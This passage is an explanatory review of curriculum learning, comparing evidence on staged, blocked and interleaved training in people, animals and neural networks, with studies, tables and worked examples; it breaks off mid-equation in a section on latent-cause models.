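# Curriculum learning in humans and machines: does staged training help artificial agents as much as it helps people?

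## The claim, and how the benefit of a curriculum is measured

A curriculum is a planned order or mixture of training material that changes as learning progresses, usually from easy to hard. Schools and animal trainers use curricula, and since the early 1990s some researchers have tried them on machines, a practice now called curriculum learning. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with Quick Chess, a children's game that begins with only pawns on a five-by-five board, then adds the king, and keeps adding pieces and squares until the player reaches ordinary chess.

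People often say that humans learn better from curricula and from watching others, while artificial agents gain less from staged training. That sentence packs together three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- People learn better from staged training than from the same training without the stages.
- Artificial agents gain less from staging than people do.
- People gain more than artificial agents do from watching others.

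In the most recent statement of the contrast between people and machines, *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write that people often benefit when simple rules come before exceptions, whereas curricula do not reliably improve artificial neural networks. Plaat (2026), however, holds in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs with a preface from 2020, that machines show "the same improvements" from a good curriculum as schoolchildren do.

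The claim about watching others has no such clear source. It tends to accompany the more general observation that people learn from remarkably little experience, and at least one writer on the brain would dispute how it is usually stated. In the comments under *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes lists the brain's lack of "true" imitative learning among its differences from large language models. If Byrnes is right, people may still learn a great deal by watching, but not in the way machines do.

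### How networks and agents learn

An artificial neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers in it, its weights. Training means changing the weights. In supervised learning, where every example comes with the right answer, the computer feeds an example through the network, compares the output with the answer and expresses the mismatch as one number, the loss. It then works out the gradient, which gives for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step the other way:

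$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $L$ is the loss and the learning rate, $\eta$, sets the size of the step. With a weight of 0.50, a slope of 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 0.30. Training then repeats the update with the next example (in practice, a small batch of them) and continues for thousands or billions of steps.

Each step starts from where the last one ended, so the order of the examples can matter. The usual practice, uniform sampling, makes no use of order and draws examples at random from the same pool throughout training. This also guards against catastrophic interference, in which a network that trains on one task and then on another tends to lose the earlier skill. Psychologists distinguish blocked training, which presents one task at a time, from interleaved training, which mixes the tasks. A tennis player could hit a hundred forehands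 and then a hundred backhands (blocked) or switch between them at random (interleaved). Neither schedule is a curriculum in itself, since a forehand is not an easier version of a backhand.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the learner, or agent, learns from rewards rather than from right answers. It observes the state of its environment and picks an action according to its policy, which is often a network that turns states into probabilities over actions. Some actions bring a numerical reward. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end state, such as a single game of chess, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward the agent can expect per episode. When the reward is sparse, such as one point for winning and nothing before that, an untrained agent may hardly ever receive any. If it must get ten two-way choices right before the reward arrives, an agent acting at random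 succeeds about once in 1,024 episodes. With five choices, it succeeds about once in 32.

Supervised learning and RL are better discussed separately than lumped together as "machines", because a curriculum does different things in each. In supervised learning, it rearranges examples the network could have had anyway. In RL, as Narvekar and colleagues point out, the experience an agent collects depends on its current policy, so an easier early task can change what experience it gets.

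### From shaping to curriculum learning

Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2021), in *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks*, trace the first curriculum learning experiment to 1927, when dogs learned to tell visual stimuli apart with and without a curriculum. The psychologist B. F. Skinner later developed the technique's best-known form, shaping, which teaches a hard behaviour by rewarding a series of simpler ones that lead up to it. The computer tutor in *An intelligent tutor for planning in large partially observable environments* (2023) applies shaping to people. It starts learners on a minimal planning problem, then enlarges both the problem and the number of available moves. The tutor starts small because, as with the ten two-way choices, a beginner with more options needs more attempts to find the best one by chance.

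Computer scientists took the idea up in the 1990s. Jeffrey Elman reported in 1993 that a network learned a simple grammar if it started with a limited capacity that grew during training, a conclusion that Douglas Rohde and David Plaut seriously questioned in 1999. Ten years after that, Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, gave the practice its name in machine learning, along with a formal definition. Let $P(z)$ be the mix of examples $z$ that the learner must finally master. At stage $\lambda$, which runs from 0 to 1, training draws from

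$$Q_\lambda(z) \propto W_\lambda(z)\,P(z)$$

where $W_\lambda(z)$, between 0 and 1, sets how much each example counts at that stage. The sequence is a curriculum if no example's share $W$ ever goes down and if the entropy of $Q_\lambda$, a measure of how varied the material is, keeps going up. At the last stage every $W$ equals 1 and the learner trains on the target mix. Examples may come in late, but none drops out.

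Their experiments were small by present standards. One network learned to sort images of rectangles, ellipses and triangles after first training on an easier set of squares, circles and equilateral triangles. It did best when it spent half of its maximum of 256 passes through the data on the easy set. Another network learned to predict the next word in Wikipedia text while its vocabulary grew from 5,000 words to 20,000. At the end, the correct word had an average log rank of 2.78 among the network's guesses, against 2.83 for a network trained on the full vocabulary throughout, a small but statistically significant difference. If the logarithm is the natural one, that is a typical rank of about 16 instead of 17.

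Bengio and colleagues open by stating that humans and animals learn much better from examples in a meaningful order, but they do not test this. Narvekar and colleagues likewise assume that good curricula are crucial for people. Machine learning researchers thus took the human half of the comparison as a premise and went on to examine the machine half. *A Survey on Curriculum Learning* (2020) answers the question of whether curricula help machines with "yes, but not always". Saglietti and colleagues contrast the "equivocal benefits" in artificial systems with animal studies, where training without shaping often fails entirely and one standard task takes mice through six stages of rising difficulty. Lee, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2024), in *Why Do Animals Need Shaping?*, add that the benefit is marginal on standard supervised benchmarks and greater in reinforcement learning, a distinction that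 the popular version of the claim omits.

Andrew Saxe of University College London co-authored both those papers and the 2026 study by Rubruck and colleagues. The sharpest statements of the contrast therefore come from a fairly small group of researchers, although they rely on large tests of training order that other people ran.

### What counts as a gain

Narvekar and colleagues borrow their measures from research on transfer, the effect, good or bad, of earlier training on learning a later task. Each measure compares two agents on the target task, one trained with the curriculum and one trained from scratch. Jumpstart is the difference in their performance when they begin the target task. Time to threshold is the amount of training each needs to reach a fixed level of skill. Final performance is the level at which each stops improving.

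A curriculum can do well on one measure and badly on another. In Weinshall and colleagues' (2018) supervised experiments, a curriculum always sped up learning, especially early on, but it only sometimes improved the final result on new examples, mostly when the task was hard or the network small. Researchers could therefore call the same experiment a success if they measured early in training and see no benefit if they measured at the end.

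Time to threshold also depends on when you start counting training steps. Suppose an agent needs 10 million steps to master a task from scratch, and that each of two curricula cuts training on the target task itself to 5 million steps.

| Training plan | Steps on easy stages | Steps on target task | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0 | 10 million | 10 million | baseline |
| Short curriculum | 3 million | 5 million | 8 million | 2 million saved |
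| Long curriculum | 6 million | 5 million | 11 million | 1 million lost |

If we count only the training on the target task, the two curricula look identical, and both seem to have halved the training needed. Researchers call this treating the early stages as a sunk cost. We have to count all the training to see that the long curriculum wasted time. In the mathematical model of shaping that Lee and colleagues analyse, they do count the early stages, and the learner spends longer acquiring the component skills in those stages than learning to combine them.

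Designing the curriculum also takes effort and sometimes extra training. If the designer of the short curriculum had first tried and abandoned another set of easy stages, also 3 million steps long, the total would be 11 million steps and the curriculum would no longer save any. Narvekar and colleagues observe that people have built most RL curricula by hand, that the effort and prior knowledge involved are hard to assess, and that researchers have usually not counted them.

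Leaving the early stages out of the count is sometimes right. If they run in a simulator while the target task wears out a physical robot, only the steps on the robot matter. Better final performance is a benefit under either way of counting, provided that the agent trained from scratch has really stopped improving, because extra training would not help it catch up.

### Gain over a baseline, and absolute speed

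How much a learner gains from a curriculum over its own baseline is a different question from how fast it learns in absolute terms, though discussions of people and machines often confuse the two. Samuel Gershman of Harvard and co-authors noted that people can learn to play Atari video games well in minutes, while the best agents of the time needed hundreds of hours of play. That is a very large gap in sample efficiency, meaning how much a learner improves for a given amount of experience. But it compares one learner with another, so it doesn't show how much either would gain from an easier first level.

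A curriculum can greatly improve an agent over its own baseline and still leave it far behind people. In *Boosting Reinforcement Learning in 3D Visuospatial Tasks Through Human-Informed Curriculum Design* (2025), agents struggled when trained on the full range of problems at once, while an agent with a curriculum found a workable strategy. Its gain over its own baseline was about as large as a learner can make, but it was still far less efficient than people and often asked for the same view of the objects repeatedly.

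Absolute learning speed also depends on whether it is measured in time or in games played. Plaat argues that machines now learn the board game Go faster than humans, because the program AlphaGo Zero took days to reach a level that takes people years. In three days of training it played 4.9 million games against itself, whereas a person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000. Plaat also attributes the program's speed to a curriculum, since an opponent that improves along with the learner provides easy games first and harder ones later. Here Plaat is comparing AlphaGo Zero with the earlier AlphaGo, which trained for months. The two programs also differed in their networks and training methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the curriculum.

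Comparisons between humans and machines must also account for what the learner already knows. The essay on the sample efficiency gap gives the example of a teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours, after nearly two decades of general training. Byrnes accepts that the comparison is unfair as it stands, but maintains that no existing algorithm would match the teenager even if it had the same eighteen years.

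### The controls

To credit a gain to a curriculum, an experimenter needs to know how the same learner would have done without one, and training without a curriculum can mean several things.

- The same material in random order, with equal exposure to each item. If learners do just as well this way, the order did nothing.
- The target task only, for the same total amount of training. If this does as well, the easy stages did not earn their keep.
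- The same material in reverse order, from hard to easy. If this helps just as much, the benefit comes from having stages at all and not from putting the easy ones first.

Bengio and colleagues compared their curriculum with training on the target task alone. Because the curriculum network had seen more examples overall, they also trained a network on the easy and target images combined, and it did significantly worse than the network with the best curriculum. Training on the easy images alone gave poor results. They did not test a hard-first order, but Weinshall and colleagues did, along with an arbitrary order. Saglietti and colleagues compared easy-first, hard-first and shuffled training in their mathematical model.

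Tuning can also bias the result. Bengio and colleagues chose the learning rate and network size that worked best for the baseline and kept them for the curriculum, which if anything put the curriculum at a disadvantage. In the model of Saglietti and colleagues, hard-first training could perform best when the network's initial weights were badly chosen, but it lost that advantage once every setting was right.

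The design in Rubruck and colleagues is a good model for experiments on people. Their 207 participants learned to sort pictures of bugs into two classes over 240 trials. Most of the bugs followed a simple rule, but a quarter of the trials showed exceptions. The share of exceptions stayed constant for one group, rose from none to half for another, and fell from half to none for the third. Total exposure to each bug was the same in every group. All three groups then took the same test without feedback. Scores during training can't be compared in place of this test, because a group seeing only easy bugs will score well whether or not it is learning more.

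## Studies of staged training in people and animals

### Easy examples first

The clearest evidence that people benefit from starting easy comes from perceptual learning, in which practice makes people better at telling similar sights or sounds apart. Ivan Pavlov saw the same benefit in dogs, as Ahissar and Hochstein recount in *The reverse hierarchy theory of visual perceptual learning* (2004). He rewarded a dog after it saw an ellipse but not after it saw a circle, and the dog kept salivating at both. It learned to tell a nearly round ellipse from a circle only when he started with very elongated ellipses and gradually made them rounder. Psychologists now call this benefit the easy-to-hard effect.

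Experiments in Ahissar and Hochstein's *Task difficulty and the specificity of perceptual learning* (1997) suggest that people may need very little easy material. Volunteers looked at a field of parallel bars and judged whether one had a different tilt. This is easy if the bars stay on the screen for more than a quarter of a second, so the researchers made it hard by showing them more briefly and then covering them with a masking pattern. People who practised only the hard version typically didn't improve at all. If they first saw the display once for several seconds, practice started to work, which the researchers named the eureka effect. According to an early abstract, *Eureka one shot viewing enables perceptual learning*, people had to see the display itself, as a sketch of it was not enough.

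When Ahissar and Hochstein mixed long (easy) and short (hard) displays in the same session, volunteers improved on the long ones first and on the short ones only later. The group trained only on hard displays seems to have suffered from a lack of easy examples, and it is less clear that putting those examples first would have helped more than mixing them in.

In most studies of the easy-to-hard effect, the comparison group practises only the hard task. In *The Easy-to-Hard Effect in Human (Homo sapiens) and Rat (Rattus norvegicus)* (2008), Liu and colleagues gave one group progressively harder sounds to identify and the other extensive practice with very similar sounds. Both groups of people improved, but the progressive group became more accurate and coped better with new sounds, even though it had spent much less time on the hardest sounds. Rats improved less than people but also gained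 from progressive training.

Church and colleagues added the missing controls in *Temporal dynamics in auditory perceptual learning* (2013). Their listeners learned to tell apart birdsongs of different speeds. Some trained from easy to hard, some from hard to easy, some heard the same range of difficulty in random order, and some had only hard comparisons. The easy-to-hard group did best on the difficult comparison and the hard-to-easy group did worst. The random-order group had also heard easy examples but did worse than the easy-to-hard group, so order itself made a difference in this task.

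*Benefits of fading in perceptual learning are driven by more than dimensional attention* (Wisniewski, Radell and colleagues, 2017) compared staged training with hard-only training in the same people. Twenty listeners sorted sweeping tones into "fast" and "slow". For half of them, the low-pitched tones started easy and became harder while the high-pitched tones were hard throughout. For the other half, this was reversed. After 192 training trials, listeners did better on a final test in the pitch range where they had started easy. The effect size was 0.49, meaning that the average advantage was about half as large as its variation from one listener to the next. If those differences followed a bell curve, roughly seven listeners in ten did better with staging. The gain was real but moderate, and the sample was small. A second experiment with 18 practised listeners found the advantage again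 a day later, on a different kind of test.

Psychologists disagree about why starting easy helps. One view is that easy examples show the learner what to pay attention to. Harold Pashler and Michael Mozer taught people to sort cartoon-like faces that varied in eye size, brightness and several other features, though only horn height mattered. Starting easy helped a great deal, but the advantage disappeared when people were told in advance which feature counted. Another view is that easy practice gradually changes how the brain represents the sounds or images. Wisniewski and colleagues favour this explanation for their own task, because their listeners knew from the start that speed mattered and still gained from staging. Both mechanisms probably contribute, in proportions that vary with the task.

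Easy examples can also mislead learners. Wisniewski and colleagues cite an experiment by Brian Spiering and Gregory Ashby in which people had to combine two features of an image to classify it. Those who started with hard examples and moved to easy ones did better, presumably because the hard examples discouraged them from settling on a rule that used one feature. Easy practice is not always necessary, either. In *Differences in the Time Course of Learning*, people learned to tell apart dot patterns that formed spirals at different angles. Three sessions on the hard version improved their performance on that version more than three sessions on an easy version, which they had done almost perfectly from the start.

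### Mixing instead of blocking

For many kinds of material, people do worse when they finish one topic before starting the next than when they mix topics, which suggests that staging does not always help them. Mixing topics, known as interleaved practice, is the nearest human equivalent of uniform sampling, the random mixing that is standard for machines.

In a well-known 2008 experiment by Nate Kornell and Robert Bjork, people studied landscapes by 12 painters, six paintings each. The six paintings came one after another for half of the painters, and mixed with paintings by other artists for the rest. People then had to name the artist of paintings they had not seen, and they were more accurate for the painters whose work they had seen mixed.

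The usual explanation is that mixing makes learners compare categories. Someone who sees six Monets in a row notices what they have in common, which may also be true of a Pissarro, while someone who sees a Monet right after a Pissarro notices the differences needed to tell them apart on the test. If so, blocking should work better when categories are easy to tell apart but their members look very different from one another. The hard part is then finding what the members share, and seeing them together helps.

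The results largely fit this expectation. *Similarity matters* (Brunmair and Richter, 2019) pooled 59 studies that compared interleaved with blocked practice. Interleaving had an overall advantage of 0.42 standard deviations, enough to move an average learner from the 50th percentile to about the 66th.

| Material | Advantage of interleaving, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Paintings | 0.67 |
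| Mathematical tasks | 0.34 |
| Words | −0.39 (blocking was better) |
| All studies | 0.42 |

Brunmair and Richter found no reliable difference between interleaving and blocking for expository texts and tastes. Interleaving helped more when the categories resembled one another, as the comparison account predicts. It also helped more when the members of each category differed more. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that varied categories favour blocking, but they consider their results consistent with the account overall.

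The largest single result comes from school mathematics. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (2020), Doug Rohrer and colleagues gave 787 seventh-graders in Florida eight worksheets over about four months. Some classes got worksheets that mixed four types of problem, and others got the same problems in blocks of a single type. Both groups then did the same mixed review sheet. On a surprise test weeks later, the interleaved classes scored 62% and the blocked classes 38%. The Institute of Education Sciences, which funded the trial, gives the effect size as 0.83.

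The trial is unusually well controlled because only the order of the problems differed. But interleaving both lets learners compare different types of problem and spreads practice on each type over many weeks. Spacing is known to help memory even when there is nothing to compare, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from comparison and how much from spacing.

The Florida result also seems to have been an unusually favourable case. *Scaling Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (Matlen, 2026) reports preliminary results from a larger replication, with 813 pupils in eight school districts so far. The pupils practised for a year on an online platform. Four weeks after the last assignment, the interleaved classes were ahead by 0.18 standard deviations, about a fifth of the original effect and just short of statistical significance. A third group of pupils is still to come. If the figure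 holds, interleaving would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 57th. That is worthwhile for a change that costs little, but it is a much smaller gain than the Florida result suggested.

The evidence on motor skills is more contested. In a classic 1979 study, Shea and Morgan found that people who practised one movement at a time were faster during practice, but slower when tested later, than people who mixed the movements in random order. A coach who watches a training session can therefore easily pick the wrong schedule. *High contextual interference improves retention in motor learning* (Czyż, Wójcik and colleagues, 2024) combined 54 studies and found a medium benefit of random practice on later tests. Nearly all of the benefit came from laboratory tasks. It was almost negligible in sports and other applied settings, and too small to distinguish from zero in participants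 under 18. Their companion review, *The effect of contextual interference on transfer in motor learning* (2024), found an effect size of 0.55 in favour of mixed practice when people had to apply what they had learned to a new task.

Ammar, Trabelsi and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Contextual Interference Learning*, reviewed only sports and physical education. Across 36 studies, performance rose between the first test and a delayed one by about 25% with mixed practice and 22% with blocked practice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Czyż and colleagues dismiss an earlier review by Ammar's group as unreliable, partly because of how it searched the literature. But the two groups more or less agree that athletes can't count on much of an advantage from mixed practice, such as alternating forehands and backhands in tennis.

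### Mastery learning

Mastery learning is closer to a curriculum in the strict sense. The teacher divides a course into units, tests pupils at the end of each, and gives those who fall short more help and another test before the class moves on. The method owes much of its fame to *The 2 Sigma Problem*, an essay by the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom (1984). The essay has almost 5,000 citations, according to *Two-Sigma Tutoring* (von Hippel, 2024).

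Bloom drew on the dissertations of two doctoral students, Anania and Burke, who compared three conditions: an ordinary class of about 30, a class of the same size with mastery learning, and tutoring combined with mastery learning. The average tutored pupil finished two standard deviations ("two sigma") above the average pupil in the ordinary class, at about the 98th percentile. The average pupil in the mastery-learning class finished about one standard deviation above. The two-sigma figure is therefore the combined effect of tutoring and mastery learning, and quoting it for mastery learning alone roughly doubles Bloom's estimate.

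Later estimates are smaller. Kurt VanLehn, whose review the blog Isegoria quotes, found only two studies of human tutoring with effects near two sigma and considered them outliers. He also noted that Bloom had required different levels of mastery from the tutored pupils and the mastery classes. VanLehn's 2011 average for human tutoring was 0.79. A 1990 meta-analysis by Chen-Lin Kulik and colleagues put the average effect of mastery learning at about 0.5 across 108 evaluations. In 1987, Robert Slavin had found that mastery learning produced moderate gains on tests written by the experimenters and essentially none on standardised tests.

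Even the lower figures don't measure the effect of staging. Mastery classes and ordinary classes usually cover the same topics in the same order, but mastery pupils also get extra tests, feedback and often extra teaching time, any of which could help. A fair test of staging would give both groups the same hours and feedback, and let only one group move on before its pupils were ready.

### Shaping in animals

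Animal trainers also wait for success before they raise the difficulty, but they have a more pressing reason, because they face the same problem of sparse rewards that arises in reinforcement learning. An untrained dog will practically never roll, fetch and sit in that order by chance. Similarly, before a laboratory mouse can learn to tell two stimuli apart, it has to discover that it must poke its nose into one port, attend to what follows and then collect its reward somewhere else. University of Utah Health (2026) reports, in *New Study Uses Neural Networks to Reveal How Experience Shapes Learning*, that both mice and neural networks did better on a hard timing task after first training on a simpler task.

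Trainers have mostly worked out their sequences by hand. Tong, Iyer and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive algorithms for shaping behavior*, asked what the best sequence would be. They modelled a student that must perform $N$ correct actions in a row to earn a reward, with a teacher that sees only successes and failures and decides how many of the actions to require. The student gets step $i$ right with probability

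$$P_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(q_i+\varepsilon)}}$$

where $q_i$ is what it has learned about that step, initially zero, and $\varepsilon$ is its natural inclination towards the right action. If it starts with $K$ equally likely actions and only one is right, then $\varepsilon = -\log(K-1)$. With seven options at each of ten steps, an untrained student would get the whole sequence right about once in 282 million attempts. Some form of shaping is therefore unavoidable in this model.

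The obvious teaching strategy is to require one more step each time the student's success rate passes a threshold. Tong and colleagues found that this works until $\varepsilon$ falls below about −1.7, then fails abruptly. In the example, it works with six options per step but fails with seven.

The reason is extinction, the fading of a learned behaviour when the reward stops. Suppose the student has mastered five steps and the teacher starts to require six. The student performs the first five, gets the sixth wrong and receives no reward. After several failures, it begins to unlearn the fifth step, then the fourth, and so on. If it happens on the sixth step soon enough, the new rewards restore the earlier ones. If there are too many wrong options, it unlearns the earlier steps before it finds the sixth, and it stays stuck because the teacher never lowers the requirement.

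To find a better strategy, Tong and colleagues wrote a teacher that estimates the student's hidden state from its record and plans ahead. It did not climb steadily. It kept dropping back to easier versions whenever extinction set in, let the student recover, and then raised the difficulty again. They condensed this into a simple rule that did about as well:

- If the success rate is high enough, make the task harder.
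- If it is lower but still rising, stay at the same level.
- If it is low and has stopped rising, make the task easier.

Both versions succeeded in cases where the steady teacher failed.

This account of why good trainers go back a step is persuasive, but all the students were simulated. Real dogs and mice may forget more slowly than the simulated ones, or have habits that the model leaves out, and nobody in the study trained an animal with the rule. The result also applies only to tasks in which the reward comes at the end of a chain of steps. In an algebra problem, by contrast, a pupil who gets five steps right and the sixth wrong can see which step failed, and the teacher can give credit for the other five.

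### Puzzles from The Witness

Most experiments on people last about an hour, and the participants have agreed to stay. In *Learning Curricula for Humans*, Lelis, Nova and colleagues (2022) tested curricula on volunteers who could leave at any time. They used a type of puzzle from the video game The Witness, in which the player draws a line across a grid to separate black squares from white ones. The game never states the rules, so players work them out from a series of nine puzzles.

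The researchers wanted to know whether a program could design such a series. Their program combines a search through possible moves with a neural network that suggests which moves to try. It attempts a large set of puzzles with a very small search limit, trains the network on those it solves, and tries the rest again, doubling the limit whenever it makes no progress. It ranks the puzzles it solves sooner as easier. Averaged over 100 runs, its ranking of the game's nine puzzles exactly matched the order the game's designer had chosen.

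Lelis and colleagues then assigned 685 people at random to one of five sets of nine practice puzzles, followed by three test puzzles.

| Practice puzzles | Quit before the test | Test puzzles solved (of 3) | Attempts per test puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game's nine, in the designer's order | 39% | 2.08 | 3.95 |
| The game's nine, in random order | 50% | 1.92 | 3.76 |
| The game's nine, in reverse order | 63% | 1.72 | 4.13 |
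| Nine drawn at random from 2,369 | 63% | 2.09 | 3.30 |
| Nine chosen and ordered by the program | 48% | 2.03 | 2.26 |

The order of the puzzles most clearly affected whether people stayed. Far more people quit when the hardest puzzles came first. Fewer quit with the designer's order than with a random one (39% against 50%), as one would expect, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among those who reached the test, the five groups solved about the same number of puzzles.

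That last comparison is hard to interpret because people who finish a discouraging series are probably more able or more stubborn, so the reverse-order group may have learned less than its score suggests. The evidence of extra learning is strongest for the series the program selected. People who finished it needed about 40% fewer attempts per test puzzle than people who had the designer's series, and its drop-out rate was not much higher. But its last practice puzzle required the player to separate squares of the same colour, a rare trick that the first test puzzle also required and that the game's nine puzzles did not include. The program may have helped more by choosing the right material than by putting it in the right order.

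A curriculum helps keep people from giving up, which may be one of its most important benefits in schools. This benefit has no direct counterpart in a neural network, which trains for as long as its operator runs it.

### How large and how general the human benefit is

The evidence supports a large benefit from staged training mainly where beginners can't get started on the full task at all, as with a long chain of unrewarded actions or a display too brief to make out. The popular claim that staging helps people a lot in most tasks is therefore too broad. Where people can already make some progress, typical gains are around half a standard deviation at best. In those cases, whether an easy start or a block of similar items helps depends on what the learner has to work out, and in some tasks the more orderly schedule does harm.

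The comparison most relevant to machines is between staged training and the same material in random order, and there is also less human evidence on it than its reputation suggests. Of the easy-to-hard experiments described here, only the birdsong study and the Witness study made that comparison. Staged training was clearly better in the birdsong study. In the Witness study, it may have kept more people from quitting, but those who stayed solved about as many puzzles either way.

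## Experiments in which people and neural networks learn several tasks in sequence

People and neural networks differ most when they must learn two tasks that call for different responses to the same material. People often do better if they finish one task before starting the other, but an ordinary network trained in that order loses the ability to do the first task. These experiments compare blocked with interleaved training, so they don't directly test whether it helps to start with easier material.

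### How a second task erases the first

Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, asked people to decide which trees to plant in two virtual gardens. The trees had five levels of leafiness and five of branchiness. A tree's growth depended only on its leafiness in one garden and only on its branchiness in the other. Participants had to learn these rules from the points they won or lost.

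A toy network shows why it is risky to train on one garden at a time. Suppose it scores each tree as

$$\text{score} = w_1 \times \text{leafiness} + w_2 \times \text{branchiness}$$

where both features run from −2 to 2. The right score is the tree's leafiness in the north and its branchiness in the south. After training in the north, the weights are $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$, and every score is right.

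Training then moves to the south, where the first tree has leafiness 2 and branchiness −2. The network scores it 2 when the right score is −2, an error of 4. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for each weight is the error times the feature, which is 8 for $w_1$ and −8 for $w_2$. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weights become 0.6 and 0.4. This one tree has undone 40% of what the network learned about leafiness. Further southern trees push the weights towards 0 and 1, where the network scores southern trees perfectly but is useless in the north.

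In catastrophic interference, a neural network gets worse at one task as it learns a second. Both tasks use the same weights, and the loss on the second task doesn't increase when performance on the first drops, so gradient descent doesn't preserve performance on the first task. The same thing can happen between the stages of a reinforcement learning curriculum.

If trees from the two gardens are interleaved, their gradients pull the toy network's weights in opposing directions until both weights settle near 0.5, which is wrong for either garden. The network can't do better because its input doesn't include which garden a tree is in. A larger network that also receives the garden as input can find weights that work for both, and interleaving keeps supplying gradients from both gardens during training.

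Engineers usually reduce forgetting with replay, in which the network keeps training on old examples while it learns new ones. Rijksuniversiteit Groningen's *Vergeetachtig neuraal netwerk laat zien hoe mensen leren* (2026), a Dutch university news article, explains that replay generally works by the end of training, but that performance on the old task still dips temporarily when the new one begins. Researchers at Groningen and KU Leuven have asked whether people show the same dip.

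### People after blocked and interleaved training

Participants in the main tree experiment each trained on 200 trees per garden. One group did all 200 in one garden and then all 200 in the other. A second group changed garden every 20 trees, a third changed every two, and a fourth switched between gardens at random. Everyone then took the same 200-trial test, which used new trees, mixed the gardens at random and gave no feedback.

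The group that had changed garden only once did best, beating the random group by 0.47 standard deviations and the group that switched every two trees by 0.80. It did better even on trials where the garden had just changed, although its members had practised only one such change. People who had trained on mixed gardens were more likely to apply a single diagonal rule in both gardens, much like the toy network's compromise of 0.5 and 0.5.

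The researchers then gave the task to image-recognition networks, with 10,000 training trees per garden and 20 networks on each schedule. The networks trained on mixed gardens quickly reached near-perfect scores in both. Those trained in blocks did just as well in the second garden but fell back to chance in the first.

Two details weaken the human result. The analysis excluded people who scored 55% or lower on the test, about a quarter of the 768 recruited across all the experiments. If one schedule produced more low scorers than another, excluding them would have made that schedule look better than it was. The accuracy advantage of training in blocks also disappeared when the researchers rotated the rules so that each depended on a combination of leafiness and branchiness. People trained in blocks still kept the two rules further apart, but they made more random errors.

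Learning in blocks can also help people combine what they have learned. In Dekker, Otto and Summerfield's *Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization* (2022), people dragged a cartoon pirate to the spot on the screen indicated by a coloured shape. One feature, colour or shape, gave the column and the other the row in the grid version, or the angle and the distance from the centre in the circular version. In each of 14 rounds, people practised nine of the 25 coloured shapes with feedback, then placed the other 16 without it. Someone who had worked out what red meant and what a crab meant could place a red crab they had never practised.

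The nine practice items filled one row and one column of the grid, or their circular equivalents. The blocked group saw the row and then the column, or the reverse. The interleaved group saw the same nine items in shuffled order. The table shows how many learners placed the unpractised shapes more accurately than chance in the second half of the experiment.

| Layout and schedule | People | Plain networks | Networks with gates |
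|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, blocked | 47 of 58 | 1 of 58 | 47 of 58 |
| Grid, interleaved | 36 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 45 of 60 |
| Circular, blocked | 57 of 62 | 13 of 62 | 52 of 62 |
| Circular, interleaved | 48 of 60 | 14 of 60 | 43 of 60 |

Only the order differed in this experiment, and blocks helped people in both layouts, though the difference in the circular counts fell just short of statistical significance. The plain networks learned the nine practice items under every schedule, so unlike the networks in the tree experiment, they hadn't forgotten anything. Their problem was that many different sets of weights reproduce nine locations, and most of those sets put the other 16 in the wrong places.

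Beukers, Collin and colleagues (2024) report the largest gap between schedules in *Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas*. A schema is a learned pattern of how a kind of event unfolds, such as a visit to a restaurant. Participants read 200 short stories about customers at either the Jungle Brew House or the Deep Ocean Cafe, and repeatedly chose which of two events would come next. The same events occurred in both places, but what followed each event in one place was the opposite of what followed it in the other. Participants could predict nearly everything if they remembered where the story was set, but would be right half the time if they ignored the setting.

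The blocked group read 40 stories from one place, then 40 from the other, and repeated the cycle. The interleaved group read stories that alternated between the two places. After 160 stories, both groups read 40 test stories in which the place varied at random.

| Schedule | People analysed | Correct predictions at test |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 33 | 88% |
| Interleaved | 39 | 59% |
| Blocked, repeat experiment | 26 | 90% |
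| Interleaved, repeat experiment | 24 | 65% |
| Interleaved, with the setting pointed out | 31 | 68% |

People in the last group were told to attend to the setting, which appeared in bold in every sentence, but they still did much worse than the blocked groups. The researchers excluded many participants for failing attention checks (only 26 of 63 remained in one group), but the advantage of blocking held when they included everyone. A weaker advantage also appeared in three further samples of people who watched animated films of invented wedding customs over two days.

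Beukers and colleagues gave the same sequences to a standard recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, and got the reverse of the human results. When the stories alternated, the network learned both patterns within the 160 stories that people had read. When they came in blocks, it predicted every story by the rules of the place it had trained on last.

### Why blocks might help people

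One explanation is that, even before training, people see the material in a way that keeps the tasks separate. Flesch and colleagues tested this by asking new volunteers to arrange pictures of trees by similarity before any training. Those who spontaneously sorted the trees by leafiness and branchiness gained more from blocked training than the others, but only when each rule depended on just one of those features.

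The researchers then tried to give a network the same head start. They first trained a separate network to compress pictures of trees into two numbers and rebuild the pictures from them, and the numbers came to represent leafiness and branchiness. A network that received these numbers instead of raw pixels forgot less about the first garden after blocked training, but still forgot a lot. This head start also fit the experiment better than anyone's childhood experience would, since the pictures varied only in the two features that the gardens required.

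Another explanation is that people learn which things go together by noticing which ones change together. Dekker and colleagues built this into the gated networks in the table above. The gate on each connection between a feature of the cue and a direction of movement starts closed, and opens if the two keep changing together from one trial to the next. When only the colour changes and the target moves only sideways, the gate between colour and sideways movement opens and the others stay shut. When everything changes at once, it is less clear which gates should open. The modified networks reproduced most of the human pattern. The number that learned successfully did not differ reliably between schedules, but their average scores on the unpractised shapes were higher after blocked training.

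Latent-cause models explain the story experiment in another way. They assume that a learner sorts experience into contexts, or causes, and keeps separate knowledge about each. When an event $e$ occurs, the model works out how probable each cause $k$ is:

$$P(k \mid e) \propto P(e \mid k)\,P(k)$$

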